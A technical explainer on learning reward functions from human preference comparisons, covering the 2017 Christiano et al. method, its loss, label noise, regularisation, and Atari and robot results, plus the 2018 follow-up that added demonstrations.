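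As $L$ increases, the first term grows because longer clips mean fewer of them, and the second term shrinks. The second term comes from assuming that labellers also predict how well the agent will do after the clip ends, with an error of up to $\nu$. The 2017 contractors were not supposed to consider what happens after the clip. With $\gamma = 0.99$, going from 5 steps to 40 makes the first term 2.8 times as large and cuts the second by about 30 percent.

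In a test on a simulated running robot, with clips of 5 to 40 steps, the best clip length increased with the number of steps the labeller could watch. However, the labeller was a program, and the formula counts only the steps watched, not the time people need to understand what they are seeing. The 2017 team avoided very short clips because of that time.

The clip length that suited most games may have been too short for Q\*bert. The agent trained on human answers never got past the first level, and Christiano and colleagues suspected that the clips were confusing and hard to judge. Consistent with this, Ibarz and colleagues later found that, over 25 steps, a reward model trained on human answers missed fine distinctions in Q\*bert, such as whether the agent had covered one tile or two, while a model trained on simulated answers captured them.

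### A few hundred bits an hour

The clips are short, so labellers can answer quickly, but each answer provides very little information. Ibarz and colleagues called this one of the two main weaknesses of learning from preferences. They said each person provides only a few hundred bits per hour.

They counted on 750 labels an hour, or one every 4.8 seconds. At one bit each, that is at most 750 bits, leaving ties aside. Mistakes reduce it further. If a labeller picks the wrong clip with probability $p$, an answer carries at most

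$$1 + p\log_2 p + (1-p)\log_2(1-p)$$

bits. The mistake rates in the 2018 experiments were between 5 and 10 percent, which gives 0.71 to 0.53 bits per answer, or roughly 535 to 400 bits an hour. The real figure is lower still, because many answers are predictable. If the reward model is already 90 percent sure which clip a perfect labeller will choose, the answer adds only about 0.47 bits on average.

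OpenAI counted each answer as one bit when it reported that the backflip took about 900 bits of feedback. By the same count, the 5,500 comparisons for an Atari game come to less than 700 bytes, about the size of a short paragraph of plain text.

Labellers can give more information per hour if they choose among more than two options. Picking the best of four texts, as people did in later work on language models, can give up to two bits, though reading four texts takes longer. In *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025), people sorted clips into two groups and said which group was better. Experts recorded 86.7 percent more preferences this way than they did with pairs in the same time. The gain in information is probably smaller, because preferences from a single judgement about two groups are not independent.

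## Fitting a reward function to the answers

The labeller picks the better of two clips, but the agent needs a reward for every step. Christiano and colleagues assumed that each step has a hidden reward, that people compare clips by adding up these rewards, and that they are more likely to choose the clip with the higher total as the difference between the totals grows. They then trained the reward model to find the rewards that make the recorded answers most probable.

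### From rewards to probabilities

Let $\hat{r}(o_t, a_t)$ be the predicted reward for a step with observation $o_t$ and action $a_t$. (On Atari it depends on the last four frames instead.) The summed reward of clip $i$ is

$$R_i = \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^i, a_t^i),$$

and the predicted probability that the labeller prefers the first clip is

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{e^{R_1}}{e^{R_1} + e^{R_2}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(R_1 - R_2)}}.$$

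Dividing the top and bottom of the first fraction by $e^{R_1}$ gives the second, which is the logistic function of the difference $R_1 - R_2$. Equal sums give a probability of 0.5, a difference of 1 gives 0.73 and a difference of 3 gives 0.95. The sum has no discount factor, so a ship shot in the first frame counts as much as one shot in the last. The team noted that discounting would also be reasonable.

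This is the Bradley-Terry model, a 1952 method for ranking items from paired comparisons. It is a special case of the Luce-Shepard choice rule from psychology, in which the probability of choosing an option is proportional to the exponential of its value. The Elo rating system in chess uses the same model. A lead of 400 Elo points means odds of ten to one, so one unit of summed reward equals about 174 points.

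A clip may appear in only one comparison, whereas a chess player earns a rating over many games. The reward model therefore computes a clip's score from its contents, so an answer about one clip also changes the scores of similar clips.

To fit the reward model, the training program minimises the cross-entropy loss over the set $\mathcal{D}$ of recorded comparisons:

$$\text{loss}(\hat{r}) = -\sum_{(\sigma^1, \sigma^2, \mu) \in \mathcal{D}} \mu(1) \ln \hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] + \mu(2) \ln \hat{P}[\sigma^2 \succ \sigma^1],$$

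where the minus sign applies to both terms and $\mu(1)$ and $\mu(2)$ are the two numbers that record the answer.

Suppose the predicted rewards add up to 2.0 in the left clip and 0.5 in the right. The difference is 1.5, so the predicted probability that the labeller prefers the left clip is 0.818. If the labeller chooses the left clip, the loss is $-\ln 0.818 = 0.20$. If the labeller chooses the right clip, the loss is $-\ln 0.182 = 1.70$, and training pulls the two sums closer together. If the labeller marks a tie, the loss is the average of the two, 0.95.

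The loss for a tie is lowest when the sums are equal, and even then it is $\ln 2 \approx 0.69$, so a game with many ties has a high average loss however good the reward model is. Even a loss well above this minimum can be harmless. In Ibarz and colleagues' 2018 Atari experiments, the loss on Enduro was more than four times the minimum, yet the agent played well. Enduro awards points continuously according to the car's speed, so the simulated labeller kept preferring one of two nearly identical clips. The reward model missed those distinctions but learned the important events, such as crashes.

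### Allowing for slips

Under the formula, mistakes become very rare when two clips differ greatly in reward. At a difference of 10, the labeller should choose the worse clip about once in 22,000 comparisons. People press the wrong key more often than that, even when the choice is easy. Without a correction, one slip at a difference of 10 adds as much to the loss as fifty correct answers in the example above.

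Christiano and colleagues therefore assumed that the labeller answers at random 10 percent of the time. Half of the random answers go to each clip, so the loss uses

$$\hat{P}_e = 0.9\,\hat{P} + 0.05$$

in place of $\hat{P}$. This probability never drops below 0.05, so no single answer can cost more than $-\ln 0.05 = 3.0$.

| Difference in summed reward | Labeller's choice | Loss without the correction | Loss with it |
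|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | higher-scoring clip | 0.20 | 0.24 |
| 1.5 | lower-scoring clip | 1.70 | 1.54 |
| 10 | higher-scoring clip | 0.00005 | 0.05 |
| 10 | lower-scoring clip | 10.0 | 3.0 |

The effect on training is even larger than the table shows, because training follows the slope of the loss. For a slip at a difference of 10, the slope falls from about 1 to less than 0.001, so the slip hardly changes the reward model. The drawback is that when the reward model is confidently wrong about some behaviour, a labeller's accurate answers about it also have little effect, because training treats them the same way as slips.

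A person who answers at random 10 percent of the time chooses the wrong clip 5 percent of the time, the low end of the 5 to 10 percent that Ibarz and colleagues later measured. The 2017 team did not report testing the method without this correction.

### Many weights, few labels

The Atari reward model takes in four stacked frames of 84 by 84 pixels. It has four convolutional layers, which scan the image for small patterns, followed by a layer of 64 units. This works out to more than 60,000 adjustable weights, but the training buffer held at most 3,000 comparisons. A network this large could memorise the answers, for example by tying a preference to one particular arrangement of enemy ships, and then score new clips badly. The team took several precautions against this problem, known as overfitting.

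They trained an ensemble of three reward models and averaged their predictions. Each model had its own training set, drawn from the recorded comparisons with replacement, so that some comparisons came up several times and others not at all. The models then make somewhat different mistakes, which partly cancel out in the average. Before averaging, the system normalises each model's output, since otherwise the model with the largest rewards would dominate. (The team also used disagreement within the ensemble to choose which clips to show people.)

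For each reward model, *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* held out a fraction $1/e$ of the comparisons, about 37 percent, to check the model's predictions on answers it had not trained on. The fraction probably comes from sampling with replacement, because drawing as many comparisons as the dataset contains misses about $1/e$ of them on average.

A third precaution was $\ell_2$ regularisation, which adds $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared weights to the loss. This penalty discourages the large weights that a network needs to memorise odd cases. A fixed $\lambda$ would be hard to choose in advance because the comparisons keep changing during a run, so the system adjusted $\lambda$ to keep the loss on the held-out comparisons between 1.1 and 1.5 times the training loss.

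In Ibarz and colleagues' version, the penalty starts at $\lambda = 0.0001$ and changes by 0.1 percent at each training step. It rises if the held-out loss is more than 50 percent above the training loss and falls if it is less than 10 percent above. For example, if the training loss were 0.30 and the held-out loss 0.50, the gap would be 67 percent, so $\lambda$ would rise, doubling after about 700 steps if the gap persisted. The penalty falls when the two losses are almost equal because the network can probably fit the answers more closely without overfitting.

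On Atari the team also used dropout, which switches off a random half of the signals in the convolutional layers at each training step so that the network can't depend too heavily on any one. The 2018 system by Ibarz and colleagues kept dropout and the adaptive penalty but used a single reward model. It also added random noise to the pixels and penalised large predicted rewards. Ibarz and colleagues tried starting from a network already trained on photographs, which helped slightly in a few games. They also tried learning from unlabelled frames, which made little difference.

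The 2017 experiments leave unclear how much regularisation mattered. In one, the team removed the $\ell_2$ penalty and kept only dropout, using 700 simulated answers on each robot task and 5,500 on each Atari game. They published the learning curves without commenting on them. The test also provides little evidence about real labellers, because a simulated labeller makes no mistakes and so gave the reward model no wrong answers to memorise. Another experiment removed the ensemble, but it doesn't isolate the effect of averaging because it also changed how the system chose its questions.

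### What comparisons leave open

Even without overfitting, the comparisons leave some properties of the reward undetermined. One is the zero point, which the system has to set by rescaling. All the clips for a task have the same length, so adding a constant $c$ to the reward of every step changes their sums equally. If two clips had different lengths $k_1$ and $k_2$, the difference between their sums would change by $c(k_1 - k_2)$, and the answers would contain some evidence about $c$. Ren and Xie (2026), in *When Does Trajectory-Level Supervision Permit Efficient Offline Reinforcement Learning?*, note that comparisons of whole trajectories also leave a uniform shift undetermined, but that the shift doesn't affect which policy is best.

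The size of the rewards is harder to determine, although in theory the formula does so. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, proved that unlimited comparisons would determine the reward of every possible step, provided that people compared fragments of all lengths and made mistakes exactly as often as the formula predicts. Mistakes provide the information about size because they become rarer as the difference in reward grows. If people prefer one clip to another 73 percent of the time, the preferred clip's summed reward is higher by 1.

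Assmus and colleagues use this in their algorithm, which trains the policy without a reward model. They ask a labeller or a panel to compare the same pair several times, then convert the share of votes back into a difference in reward. If eight out of ten answers favour the first clip, the difference is $\ln(0.8/0.2)$, or about 1.4. But this takes ten answers for one pair, and if all ten agree, the estimate is infinite.

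In the example from Ibarz and colleagues, rewards of 10 and 11 look the same as rewards of 10 and 100 because each pair gets only one answer, so there is no share of votes to work from. A labeller who followed the formula would wrongly prefer the 10 to the 11 about 27 percent of the time and would practically never prefer it to the 100, but that difference can only be seen over repeated answers. A simulated labeller that never errs would always prefer the higher reward, so even a thousand answers wouldn't show the difference.

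Error-free comparisons can still show roughly how large rewards are relative to one another when clips contain several events. If the labeller prefers shooting one large ship to shooting two small ones, but prefers shooting three small ones to shooting the large one, the large ship is worth between two and three small ones.

If the answers are consistent with each other, no finite reward scale minimises the loss. In the worked example, doubling every reward changes the sums to 4.0 and 1.0 and cuts the loss from 0.20 to 0.05, and doubling again cuts it further. Only regularisation stops the rewards from growing, so their overall scale depends more on $\lambda$ than on the labeller.

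Rescaling afterwards corrects the overall scale but not the ratio between a large reward and a small one. In the submarine game Seaquest, collecting all the divers and bringing them to the surface earns far more than shooting enemies. Ibarz and colleagues found that comparisons did not capture the size of this gap.

### From clip totals to single steps

The loss depends only on each clip's total reward, but the policy trains on the reward for each step. If the predicted rewards for a 25-step BeamRider clip sum to 2.0, the reward model could have assigned 2.0 to the step where the enemy ship explodes and nothing to the rest, or 0.08 to every step. Both predict the same answer, so they have the same loss. An answer also pushes all 25 predicted rewards up or down by the same amount, because the gradient of the loss is the same for every term in the sum.

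The reward model can learn which steps mattered only by comparing across clips. Explosions appear mostly in clips that people prefer, while empty space appears in both preferred and rejected clips, so over many answers the increases and decreases in its predicted reward roughly cancel. Anything that regularly accompanies an explosion, such as a shot on its way to the target, also gets some of the reward. This can be useful. Christiano and colleagues thought that learned rewards sometimes worked slightly better than the true reward because they also rewarded behaviour that usually leads to success.

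Ren and Xie calculated how many trajectories a learner needs in a fixed, recorded dataset when each whole trajectory has only one label. If each trajectory has $H$ steps and the learned policy should come within $\varepsilon$ of the best total reward, the number required with one noisy score per trajectory grows as $H^4/\varepsilon^2$. The known lower bound when every step has its own reward is of order $H^3/\varepsilon^2$. The extra factor of $H$ appears even in a simple chain with two actions and no randomness in the environment, so it comes purely from compressing $H$ rewards into one number. Their guarantee for comparisons has the same dependence on $H$, if people answer according to the Bradley-Terry model.

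All of this assumes that a trajectory's total reward is the sum of the rewards at each step. If a trajectory instead counts as a success only when every step succeeds, the number of trajectories needed can grow as $2^H$.

A different approach is to avoid asking for single-step values. Taranovic, Celik and colleagues (2026), in *PAWS*, fit a model to comparisons with the same logistic formula, but it predicts each action's advantage instead of its reward, an approach related to the view that people judge clips by regret. They add up the advantages over a clip $\tau$ to get $A(\tau)$, then train the policy to imitate the recorded actions, giving every action in the clip the same weight:

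$$w(\tau) = \exp\left(\frac{A(\tau)}{\lambda}\right).$$

Here $\lambda$ controls how strongly the policy favours the best clips (it is unrelated to the regularisation penalty). The model is therefore used only on whole clips, as in training.

They tested this on ten tasks with a simulated robot arm, such as opening a door or inserting a peg, using 50 or 500 comparisons and ten runs per task. With 500 comparisons, weighting whole clips led to success in 78 percent of attempts on average, while weighting each action by its own predicted advantage gave 63 to 67 percent, depending on the type of network. With 50 comparisons, weighting whole clips gave 51 to 52 percent and weighting each action gave 40 to 44 percent. The two methods did equally well when clips were one step long, but weighting each action fell behind as clips got longer, and its results got sharply worse up to a length of about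 16 steps.

In another test, they fitted the model once on clips of 64 steps and then used shorter and shorter pieces to train the policy. Success fell from 78.2 percent with 64 steps to 75.8 with 32, 69.9 with 16 and 64.3 with 8. This is good evidence that a model can score whole clips fairly well and still score the steps inside them unreliably.

A program supplied most of the comparisons, but ten people also gave 50 answers each on two of the tasks. On door opening, the better version of PAWS succeeded 86 percent of the time, compared with 77 percent for the best rival method. On button pressing, it led by only 57 percent to 55 percent, well within the margin of error.

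PAWS mostly avoids the problem of assigning credit rather than solving it, because it gives a good action in a bad clip the same low weight as the blunder next to it. That did little harm in these tests because the recordings came from four policies of different skill, so most clips were good or bad throughout. Taranovic and colleagues expect single-step weights to do better when the quality varies from one action to the next. PAWS also learned from a fixed set of recordings, while the 2017 agent explored as it trained, so the results don't show how much single-step rewards hurt that agent.

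### Counting agreements

The cross-entropy loss isn't the only way to measure how well a reward function fits people's answers. The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient, or TAC, counts the pairs on which the two agree. If the reward function and the person agree on $C$ pairs and disagree on $D$, the coefficient is

$$\frac{C - D}{\sqrt{(C + D + T_r)(C + D + T_h)}},$$

where $T_r$ is the number of pairs that only the reward function ranks as tied and $T_h$ the number that only the person does. It runs from −1 to 1. With no ties, agreement on 90 pairs out of 100 gives 0.8.

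In *The Trajectory Alignment Coefficient in Two Acts*, Muslimani, Du and colleagues (2026) first used the coefficient (TAC) to help people who write rewards by hand. Eleven reinforcement learning practitioners adjusted the eight weights of a reward function for Lunar Lander, a game in which a spacecraft must land between two flags. All of them could see which clips an expert preferred and how their own weights scored those clips, but only six also saw the TAC. Agents trained on the rewards from these six landed on the pad 63 percent of the time on average, compared with 20 percent for the other five.

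The groups were small, and individual results varied widely around the averages. Three participants in the group of six and one in the group of five produced a reward that worked almost every time. A reward function with a high TAC ranks the given clips well but can still be a poor one to train on. One participant's reward scored 0.68 and the agent never landed on the pad, while another's scored 0.62 and the agent always did.

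Muslimani and colleagues then turned the coefficient into a loss for training reward models, called Soft-TAC. For a pair with summed rewards $G_1$ and $G_2$, it is

$$1 - y \tanh\big(\alpha (G_1 - G_2)\big),$$

where $y$ is 1 if the person prefers the first clip and −1 if they prefer the second, and $\alpha$ sets how sensitive the loss is to the difference. The loss can't exceed 2, and it flattens out when the reward model is confidently at odds with the label, so mislabelled pairs have little influence. They contrast this with cross-entropy, whose slope stays large on such pairs. But the 10 percent allowance of 2017 also flattens the loss, and their baseline, as they define it, leaves the allowance out. The advantage over the full 2017 method may therefore be smaller than the advantage they measured.

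Soft-TAC's advantage over cross-entropy was modest in the standard tests. On Lunar Lander, with 148 comparisons, agents landed on the pad 70 percent of the time with Soft-TAC and 50 percent with cross-entropy, a difference that could easily be due to chance. On Hopper, using human ratings converted into comparisons, the average return was 1,011 with Soft-TAC and 991 with cross-entropy, while training on the true reward reached 2,540.

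Cross-entropy and Soft-TAC differed most clearly in the racing game Gran Turismo 7. The researchers ranked recorded laps by lap time, which gave 1,429 comparisons, and learned a single weight, the reward for progress along the track, with the rest of the reward function fixed. Cross-entropy gave a weight of 0.5 because a minority of pairs that the model got wrong offset the effect of the others. Soft-TAC was largely unaffected by those pairs and gave a weight of 7.0. Both losses were fitted to the same comparisons, so the fourteenfold difference in weight came entirely from the choice of loss. Agents trained with the larger weight averaged 270.7 seconds per lap over 552 cars, against 277.7 with the smaller one and 276.0 with the game's default weight of 1.0.

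## Results of 2017 on simulated robots, Atari games and new behaviours

Christiano and colleagues tested the method on eight simulated robot tasks and seven Atari games, then used it to teach three behaviours that had no existing reward function. With 700 comparisons per task, the robots learned nearly as well as with the true reward. The Atari results were much more uneven, and in Q\*bert the agent trained on human comparisons never finished the first level. The new behaviours looked right to the people who had taught them, but no one measured how well the agents performed them.

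### How the team measured success

On each benchmark task, the team trained some agents on people's comparisons, some on a simulated labeller's comparisons, and some directly on the true reward. They scored every agent on the true reward. They wanted the agents that learned from comparisons to come close to ordinary training, not beat it, while using far less feedback.

Five of the robot tasks involve moving a body: Hopper, Walker, Swimmer, Half-Cheetah and Ant. In Reacher, an arm has to touch a target, and the other two tasks are balancing a pendulum and a double pendulum. People answered 700 questions per robot task, and the simulated labeller answered 350, 700 or 1,400.

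On Atari, people provided 5,500 labels per game. The paper lists the simulated amounts as 350, 700 and 1,400, the same as for the robots. This is almost certainly a copying error, because the paper also discusses results from 3,300 simulated labels and compares human labels with an equal number of simulated ones, which would take 5,500.

The curves for simulated labels and for the true reward are averages of five runs on the robots and three on Atari, but the human curves come from a single run per task. This is a serious weakness because training is very unstable, as Rahtz found in *Lessons Learned Reproducing a Deep Reinforcement Learning Paper*. A small gap between a human curve and a simulated one could therefore be due to chance.

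Contractors labelled six of the eight simulated robot tasks. One of the paper's authors labelled the other two, Reacher and Half-Cheetah, because time ran short.

### Robots

Agents trained with 700 labels nearly matched agents trained on the true reward on all eight tasks. Their average performance was comparable, but training was less stable and results varied more from run to run. The paper shows these results as learning curves, without a table of scores, so "nearly" is the team's own judgement.

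Human labels were usually a little less effective than simulated ones. Depending on the task, they ranged from equally efficient to half as efficient.

The robot tasks were a fairly easy test for the reward model because their true rewards are simple formulas in the robot's positions and velocities, with at most squares or products of two of these values. Christiano and colleagues noted that a simpler reward model would have been enough for these tasks. They used a neural network so that the same system could also learn rewards without a simple formula.

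Later results with human data on two of the same robots were worse. Muslimani and colleagues trained reward models on thousands of comparisons per person, derived from ratings. Their Reacher agents averaged −23 with one loss function and −31 with the other, while agents trained on the true reward reached −3.5 (closer to zero is better). Their Hopper agents also scored well below those trained on the true reward. Much of the difference from the 2017 results is probably because Muslimani and colleagues fitted each reward model once, to a fixed set of clips, whereas the 2017 system kept collecting comparisons of the agent's latest behaviour.

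### When a learned reward beats the true one

With 1,400 simulated labels, the robots did slightly better than robots trained on the true reward. This is odd, because the labels were computed from the true reward and recorded only which of two clips had more of it. A peer reviewer of the paper by Christiano and colleagues called the result highly unexpected, argued that such labels should do strictly worse, and asked for a more rigorous analysis.

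The team's explanation was reward shaping, which means rewarding progress towards a goal as well as the goal itself. In Pong, the agent scores some time after the winning hit, so it learns faster if the reward model also gives a small reward for the hit. A reward model can learn to do this from simulated labels alone, as with the shots in BeamRider.

There is some evidence that the learned reward model can reward an agent before it scores. In Rahtz's reproduction of the OpenAI and DeepMind system, the reward model for Pong seemed to give a small positive reward each time the agent hit the ball, although the simulated labeller counted only points. OpenAI published videos with a bar showing the predicted reward, and described the Pong and Breakout agents as anticipating rewards.

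The comparisons do contain less information than the true reward, but the reviewer's argument isn't decisive, because an agent can learn faster from a less accurate reward if that reward is better timed. However, shaping is a better explanation for Pong than for the robots, where the advantage appeared. Most of the robots already earn reward at every step for moving in the right direction, so there is much less delay to remove. The team said the cause might also be the scale of the rewards, or the entropy bonus they added when training on a learned reward. They didn't run experiments to separate these explanations, and the reviewer found the one about shaping unsatisfying.

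The case for reward shaping by people is stronger. It rests on the Ant task, where contractors' labels led to a higher true reward than simulated labels computed from that reward. The contractors put standing upright first. The simulated labeller added a reward for speed to a small bonus for staying upright, so it could rank an ant that lurched to the right and toppled over above one that stood still. An ant has to stand before it can walk properly, so the human ranking rewarded the skills in a useful order.

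This result came from one run, and it may be due more to the instruction than to the people who followed it. A program that ranked clips by the same rule might have done as well, but the team did not test one.

Metcalf, Sarabia and colleagues ran a much more careful comparison in *Can You Rely on Synthetic Labellers in Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning?* (2024). They called earlier tests with human feedback, including the 2017 ones, cursory. Their simulated two-legged robot had to stand, walk or run. Fifty people judged every pair of clips, and the majority answer became the label. Each agent learned from 1,000 labelled pairs, and the scores below are averages over ten runs. A score of 1 means the agent did as well as one trained on the true reward.

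| Stage | Labels | Stand | Walk | Run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate test after the first round of labels | Human | 0.66 | 0.87 | 1.01 |
| | Simulated | 0.54 | 0.69 | 0.96 |
| Full training, up to step 190,000 | Human | 0.59 | 0.56 | 0.40 |
| | Simulated | 0.60 | 0.54 | 0.42 |
| Full training, steps 190,000 to 500,000 | Human | 0.61 | 0.80 | 0.53 |
| | Simulated | 0.96 | 0.91 | 0.60 |

In the first-round test, both kinds of labeller judged the same clips of an agent that knew nothing about the task, and the human labels worked better. This fits the Ant result. People seem to be good at telling which of two very poor attempts is slightly better. Once the robot was close to the target behaviour, human labels were less useful, and the simulated labels worked better on all three tasks. Metcalf and colleagues used a newer learning algorithm and a crowd instead of a single contractor, so the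 point at which simulated labels become better may have been different in 2017.

Newer methods still score somewhat higher with simulated labels than with human ones. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) lists scores for seven sets of robot recordings. The average was 75.5 with human labels and 78.6 with simulated ones, and most of the difference came from the two sets with a walking robot.

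### Atari, game by game

The agents in BeamRider and Pong did best. With only 3,300 simulated labels, they matched or came close to agents trained on the real score.

Seaquest and Q\*bert took longer. Agents trained on simulated labels eventually got near the level of ordinary training, but they learned more slowly.

In Space Invaders and Breakout, agents trained on simulated labels never matched those trained on the real score. The Space Invaders agent still improved a lot and often passed the first level. The Breakout agent reached about 20 points, or 50 with enough labels. Clearing the first wall of bricks is worth 432 points, so even the better agent had learned little more than to return the ball a few times.

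In most games, human labels did about as well as the same number of simulated labels or slightly worse. Often they did about as well as 40 percent fewer simulated labels, so 5,500 human labels were about as useful as roughly 3,300 simulated ones. Christiano and colleagues suggested that this might be because people made mistakes, different contractors on the same run judged by different standards, or contractors worked at uneven rates. An hour of rapid labelling can produce hundreds of labels for what the agent was doing at the time and leave few for what it does next.

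Training on human answers failed most clearly on Q\*bert. Simulated labels eventually worked there, so the reward model and the learning algorithm could evidently handle the game. This suggests that the human answers were the problem, which fits the team's suspicion that the short clips were confusing, although a single bad run could also be chance.

Leike and colleagues described the failures more bluntly than the paper did, writing that the system "failed to work at all" in a couple of games, such as Q\*bert and Breakout. The paper lists Breakout among the games in which the agent improved substantially with simulated labels, but gives no separate score for human labels. Someone who read only the paper would probably be too optimistic about Breakout.

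On Enduro, by contrast, human labels beat the true reward. An untrained agent acting at random rarely passes another car, so A2C has little success to learn from. Simulated labels have the same problem. Human labellers tended to prefer any progress towards passing, so they could pick a clip in which the car sped up and closed in on traffic over one in which it crawled along, even if it passed no one in either. This gave the agent useful feedback long before its first pass.

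Labellers were supposed to judge only what happens in the clip. Crediting a car for getting into position stretches that rule, but it seems to have helped in Enduro. Another of the paper's reviewers suspected that people generally respond to how promising a situation is as well as to the reward in the clip.

The Enduro result is less impressive than it sounds because the agent beat an algorithm that was poor at this game. The agent trained on human feedback only about matched the older DQN algorithm trained on the real score. Leike and colleagues called the performance superhuman, but the human standard may have been low. In the 2018 experiments by Ibarz and colleagues, Enduro was the only game in which the agents beat the human expert under every condition, and the researchers described that expert's play as relatively poor.

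The exact ranking of the games is not very reliable. Ibarz and colleagues repeated the comparison-only setup on six of the seven games with an agent built on DQN and got significantly different results. An agent's performance on a game depends heavily on the learning algorithm as well as on the labels.

### The backflip and its hand-written rival

For the new behaviours, the team kept the settings from the benchmark tasks and changed only what the labeller was looking for. In the best-known result, Hopper learned to consistently flip backwards, land upright and repeat. This took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the agent gained about 70 hours of simulated experience.

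The rival is the reward that OpenAI's team wrote by hand in two hours. With $\omega$ for the speed of backward rotation, $h$ for height and $v$ for backward speed, their formula is

$$r = \omega\,(1 + 0.3\,h + 0.1\,p + 0.05\,v).$$

The remaining term, $p$, is the sum over the three joints of the force at each joint times how fast it is turning. It is large when the motors push hard in the direction the joints are moving. So the robot gets most of its reward for spinning backwards quickly, and a bit more for doing so high up and with vigorous movements. The formula has no term for landing or for what a good flip looks like, which may be why the flips it produced were less elegant.

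Gandhi, Oates and colleagues (2019) compared the two approaches in *Learning from Observations Using a Single Video Demonstration and Human Feedback*. They also tested their own method, in which a person rates from 1 to 5 how closely the agent's movements resemble a video of a backflip. The table gives the best result for each.

| How the agent learned | Human answers | Score on OpenAI's formula | Backflips in 8 seconds |
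|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's formula | none | 19,860 | 2 |
| Comparisons, as in 2017 | 350 | 2,064 | 1 |
| Ratings against a video | 350 | 3,365 | 2 |

Here the hand-written reward did better than comparisons. But 350 answers is well under half of what OpenAI used, and 200 of them were about random movement. The formula also measures backflips only loosely, since the agent trained on ratings did as many flips as the one trained on the formula but got about a sixth of the score.

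We can't conclude much about hand-written rewards in general from either comparison, since each tested one formula for one trick. Muslimani and colleagues' study of Lunar Lander involved more people. Practitioners working without the alignment score changed their weights 50 times on average, and their rewards were significantly worse than those learned from comparisons with the Soft-TAC loss. With the score, they made 44 changes on average, and their rewards did about as well as the learned ones. The game's standard reward, also hand-written, beat all of them and led to a landing on the pad every time. A good hand-written reward is hard to beat, but writing one is slow and most attempts aren't good.

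Writing a first attempt at a reward function has since become much quicker. *Text2Reward* (2023) gives a short reward program for Hopper's backflip, which a language model wrote without any examples to copy. Generating the reward this way removes much of the two hours of labour in OpenAI's comparison, though somebody still has to check that the result looks like a backflip. The program rewards fast rotation around the foot joint in either direction, so it doesn't specify that the flip should go backwards.

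The 2017 reward model also scored each moment of a robot's movement separately, so it could reward a single backflip but couldn't count flips. *Preference Transformer* (2023) used a reward model that considers earlier steps, and taught Hopper to do two flips per jump from 300 human answers. An agent rewarded only on the current moment failed to learn this, because the first and second rotations look the same midway through a jump.

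### One leg, level driving and the judges

The team taught Half-Cheetah, a two-legged robot that normally runs, to move forward on one leg. This took 800 comparisons and less than an hour. In Enduro, they used roughly 1,300 comparisons and 4 million frames of play to teach the agent to stay level with other cars. It stayed almost exactly even with moving cars for much of each episode, but changes in the background disrupted this.

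Level driving is a good demonstration because the game's score rewards overtaking, so the agent can't have learned the behaviour from anything built into the game. It is less clear how much the reward model learned. Rahtz reproduced the behaviour in a version of Enduro with a time limit, so that the weather never changed, and noticed that the labels covered nearly every position the car could take on the track. The reward model might simply have memorised which positions people liked. In The Register's *OpenAI, DeepMind double team to make future AI machines safer*, Amodei also cautioned that the results were so far limited to very simple environments.

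The researchers trained all three new behaviours using their own feedback. They knew the algorithm, knew what they wanted and could recognise it at a glance, so these experiments don't show that an outsider could teach a backflip in an hour. They also judged the results by eye. Their published videos show that the method can produce a backflip, but they did not report how often a flip failed or how many training attempts it took to get a good one.

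Researchers still work this way. In *LEMUR* (2026), two authors taught a simulated cheetah conflicting styles, one fast and one calm, with 200 comparisons each. They say this shows the approach is feasible but doesn't measure how non-experts would do.

The published figures for how much people had to watch don't fit the new behaviours well. Christiano and colleagues report in the abstract on the conference website that people gave feedback on about 0.1 percent of the agent's interactions, but in the paper's own abstract they report less than 1 percent. Only the second figure holds for a full Atari run. For the backflip, 900 pairs of 1.5-second clips come to 45 minutes of video out of 70 hours, or about 1.1 percent. For driving level with other cars, 1,300 pairs of 25-step clips come to 65,000 steps. That is 1.6 percent of the 4 million frames if each frame counts as a step, and about four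 times that if the 4 million includes frames the agent skips.

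## Adding demonstrations: the 2018 Atari study

The 2017 agents began by acting at random, and people could compare only what the agents did. In a game where random play hardly ever scores, the early clips all show much the same failure, so comparing them teaches the agent very little. Each comparison also provides only a small amount of information. To address both problems, Ibarz and colleagues, a DeepMind and OpenAI team that included Leike, Legg and Amodei from the 2017 project, had an expert play each game before the agent started learning. The recordings show the agent parts of the game it would not find on its own, and a few minutes of play contain thousands of the expert's choices.

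Demonstrations alone would not have been enough, because an Atari agent that only imitates usually does far worse than the person it copies. Hester, Vecerik and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Q-learning from Demonstrations*, tested pure imitation on 42 games, and the imitator scored lower than the human demonstrator in all of them. On Q\*bert, the demonstrator scored 80,700 in their worst game, while the imitator averaged 5,134.

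### Imitate first, then compare

Training followed these steps (a batch is a small random sample of the training data):

1. The expert plays several episodes of the game.
2. The policy learns to imitate the expert, for 20,000 batches.
3. The imitating policy plays, and a labeller compares 500 pairs of clips from its play.
4. The reward model trains on these answers, for 50,000 batches.
5. The policy trains on the demonstrations again, for 60,000 batches, now with rewards from the reward model.
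6. The policy plays and learns for 100,000 steps, the labeller compares new pairs of clips, and the reward model trains for another 6,250 batches. This step repeats 500 times, for 50 million steps in all.

The policy trains on the demonstrations twice because part of its learning algorithm needs a reward for every recorded step. In step 2 the reward model is still untrained and outputs only small random numbers. The team picked the clips for comparison at random.

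The learning algorithm was DQfD, which Hester and colleagues had built on DeepMind's Atari player DQN. Agents of this kind learn a function $Q(o,a)$, an estimate of the total future reward after taking action $a$ on seeing observation $o$, and nearly always take the action with the highest estimate. In its simplest form, training moves $Q(o,a)$ towards

$$\hat{r} + \gamma \max_{a'} Q(o', a'),$$

the predicted reward for the current step plus the discounted value of the best action at the next observation $o'$.

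DQfD adds a loss that applies only to the demonstrations. If the expert took action $a_E$, the loss is

$$J_E = \max_a \big[Q(o,a) + \ell(a_E, a)\big] - Q(o, a_E),$$

where $\ell$ is 0 for the expert's own action and, in the 2018 study, 1 for any other. Suppose the expert jumped, and the network values jumping at 5.0 and the best alternative at 4.6. The loss is then 5.6 − 5.0 = 0.6, and it reaches zero only when every alternative is worth at least 1 less than jumping. Hester and colleagues explain why pretraining fails without this term. The recordings contain no evidence about actions the expert never took, so the network can give them arbitrarily high values, and these then spread to the values of earlier steps.

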